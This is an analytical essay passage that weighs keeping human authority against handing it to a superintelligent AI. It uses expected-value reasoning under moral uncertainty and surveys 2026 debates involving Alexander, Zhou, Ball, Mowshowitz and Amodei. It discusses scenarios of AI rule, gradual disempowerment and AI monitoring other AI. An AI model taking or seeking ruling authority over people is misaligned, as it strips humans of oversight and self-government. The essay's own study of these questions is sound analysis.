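So far each person has had a definite λ or a range of them, but someone may think that freedom has a true value and be unsure what it is. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that people treat uncertainty about morality much as they treat uncertainty about facts. They say that when moral theories measure value on a common scale, a person should multiply an option's value under each theory by how likely she thinks that theory is to be true (her credence in it), then add up the results.

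Suppose she gives 60% credence to a theory on which λ is 0, 30% to one on which it is 10, and 10% to one on which it is 40. Her average λ is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 7. Keep scores 75 + 0.9 × 7 = 81.3, so she should choose it even though she thinks Hand over is probably better, because more is at stake if one of the theories favouring Keep is true. Buying fire insurance for a house that probably won't burn down makes sense for the same reason.

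Under this method, an unlikely theory can also determine the result if its stakes are high enough. Someone who is 99% sure that freedom has no value of its own, but gives 1% credence to a λ of 1,000, has an average λ of 10 and should choose Keep. If she instead gave that 1% to a theory on which freedom is infinitely valuable, no finite gain in welfare could change her choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this the problem of fanaticism, and note that infinite values cause a similar problem for expected utility theory when people are uncertain only about facts.

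Swamping can also work in the other direction. Suppose someone is 99% sure that λ is 50, which puts Keep 39 points ahead. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that ignores freedom but counts the welfare of enormously many future people, which raises Hand over's lead from 6 points to 6,000. Weighted by probability, Keep's lead is 0.99 × 39 = 38.6 points and Hand over's is 0.01 × 6,000 = 60 points. If she maximizes expected value, she should hand over authority because of a theory she thinks has only a 1% chance of being true.

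Weighting theories only by their credence can prevent swamping. For theories that share no common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling each theory's scores so that they all have the same spread. With only two options, Keep and Hand over, this removes differences in the size of the theories' stakes, so the option backed by more credence wins. The person with 60% credence in a λ of 0 would then choose Hand over instead of Keep.

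The three theories in her case all agree about welfare, which gives them a natural common scale, so the plain average seems more appropriate for her. How to compare such theories with one that gives freedom lexical priority is less clear. Capping the stakes of each theory would prevent any one from dominating the average, but many of the hardest cases would then depend on where the cap is set. She can at least remove each theory in turn and see whether her choice changes. If it depends on a theory to which she gives 1% credence, she has reason to re-examine that credence before making an irreversible decision.

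### Whether an AI ruler could be trusted

In late 2026, critics and supporters of a handover argued about nearly all of these inputs. Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* describes several versions. In the fifth, called "God", people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning it has the right goals. He would then prefer to let it choose the direction of humanity's future, and suggests telling it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo, who quotes the passage, thinks he favours this version but is not certain she has understood him.

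Alexander's condition removes the risk of botched control. In the running example, Hand over then scores 90, and Keep scores higher only if λ is above about 16.7. He can therefore hold his view and still value freedom. Someone with a λ of 15 could agree with him about a godlike AI known to be fully aligned, and still refuse every handover with a risk of botched control above about 1.7%. His view is also consistent with supporting a global pause, since an AI that might be built soon would not be known to be fully aligned.

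Teslo first objects to the condition itself, asking how people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and where most of humanity would get to consent. Those questions would remain even if the AI were perfectly reliable. Consent belongs in λ if it is one good among others, but if it is a requirement, Hand over is not an option until people have agreed to it, regardless of the scores.

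*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) challenges the idea of well-run control by arguing that perfect alignment is impossible, because neither a person nor a society has a single will for an AI to follow. On this view, each is a coalition of competing wills, and a permanent settlement between them creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. So some people may do badly under the ruler even if the welfare figure is 90. If average welfare under well-run control were below about 83, Keep would score higher even with a λ of zero, so the argument does not have to show that a singleton would be a disaster.

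But imperfect alignment does not by itself show that welfare would be that low. Human governments also leave people on the losing side, sometimes for generations. Zhou's stronger point is that the settlement would be permanent, whereas losers in a democracy can at least try again. He also writes "I do not consent". Like Teslo's question about consent, this is better read as a claim about what others may do to him than as an estimate of λ.

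Other critics object to rule by a superintelligence even though they expect it to be kind. Vie McCoy, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in December 2026, summarized the worry as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", according to *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026). Sparrow makes the same objection with a comparison to pets. McCoy and Alexander both describe an AI that would look after people, so they disagree mainly about λ.

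### Whether people could keep authority

Some people in the AI industry expect a handover without wanting one. Teslo quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who told her that a handover was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying and he saw no other option after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could stop. His λ may be quite high, but he thinks Keep is not really available.

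Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said that people in the industry accept it because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports his reply that its supporters have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. He thinks they would have predicted much more unemployment by now if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, presents these as his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

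Employment is only indirect evidence about who holds final authority. It shows that forecasts of displacement can be wrong, but people could keep their jobs while AI systems made more and more of the important decisions. Ball accepted that he might be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that such competition could cause people to lose their influence even if no AI seized power and no one decided to hand it over. Decision-makers at every level would face pressure to replace humans with more competitive machines, and those who resisted would lose out to those who did not. Protecting one part of society would be difficult, because companies that profited from the change could use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

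If they are right, some of the futures that follow from choosing Keep are not free. Let g be the chance that people who choose Keep and survive gradually lose their authority anyway. If this loss does not affect welfare, the break-even figure becomes 6/(0.9(1 − g)), which is about 13.3 when g is 50%. When g is 100%, no λ can justify choosing Keep, because people would give up welfare for a freedom they were going to lose. Someone who loves freedom but believes its loss is inevitable can therefore make the same choice as someone who does not care about freedom. That belief can also be self-fulfilling, since people who think resistance is pointless will not resist.

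Mowshowitz is as pessimistic as the silent consensus about humans staying in charge of a superintelligence, but he favours not building one, because he thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted and have no better plan. He criticizes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor other AI and keep well-aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz argues that even on a better path than the current one, this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Ball and Mowshowitz both want humans to remain in charge, so their main disagreement is about g.

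### What Amodei said and what others reported

The dispute about Anthropic draws on both on-the-record statements and unnamed sources. Mills's Axios report, also headlined *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), relied on people familiar with internal discussions to describe what some employees believe. It summarized the thinking of Amodei "and others" as holding that people would be irrational, and perhaps even morally wrong, to withhold control from an AI that had proved better than humans at averting disasters. This is the reporter's summary, not a quotation from Amodei. The report also mentioned an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, who dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it received full corporate approval.

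In a February interview quoted by Mills, Amodei said that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. The second statement implies a positive λ, because people would be accepting worse results to keep control. The first implies that λ is finite, at least for some decisions.

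Amodei answered the report in a long post on 25 November. He compared the question to older arguments about autocracy, and said that a central authority's greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. Castro reports that he wrote that society must never give up its legitimacy or self-determination for "efficiency or security". Read strictly, this would give self-government lexical priority even over survival, if "security" includes protection from extinction. But one sentence in a public argument is weak evidence that he would accept every consequence of that rule.

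He also distinguished between AI that governs society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he thinks more autonomy for AI in such tasks is often clearly desirable and could save many lives, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, such as AI that develops more powerful AI by itself. The distinction lets him give self-government a very high weight without giving up the benefits of AI in hospitals and cars. It works only if tasks and government stay separate, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think they might not. Each task AI takes over could look harmless on its own, while people's bargaining power declines as the tasks add up.

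Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz finds the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also says that the general public strongly opposes a handover, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports one. Her estimate did not come from a survey.

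Rival executives have also endorsed human control. Castro reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. A company gives up very little by saying that humans should stay in charge, so such a statement is weaker evidence of how much its leaders value freedom than a delayed release or an abandoned product would be.

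*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for the project and nobody would if given the chance. On this view, the whole AI industry is already making the largest decision about humanity's future without the public's consent. The free futures under Keep would then deserve their full λ only if the public gained a say in whether to build such machines, and not just in whether to obey a superintelligence once it exists.
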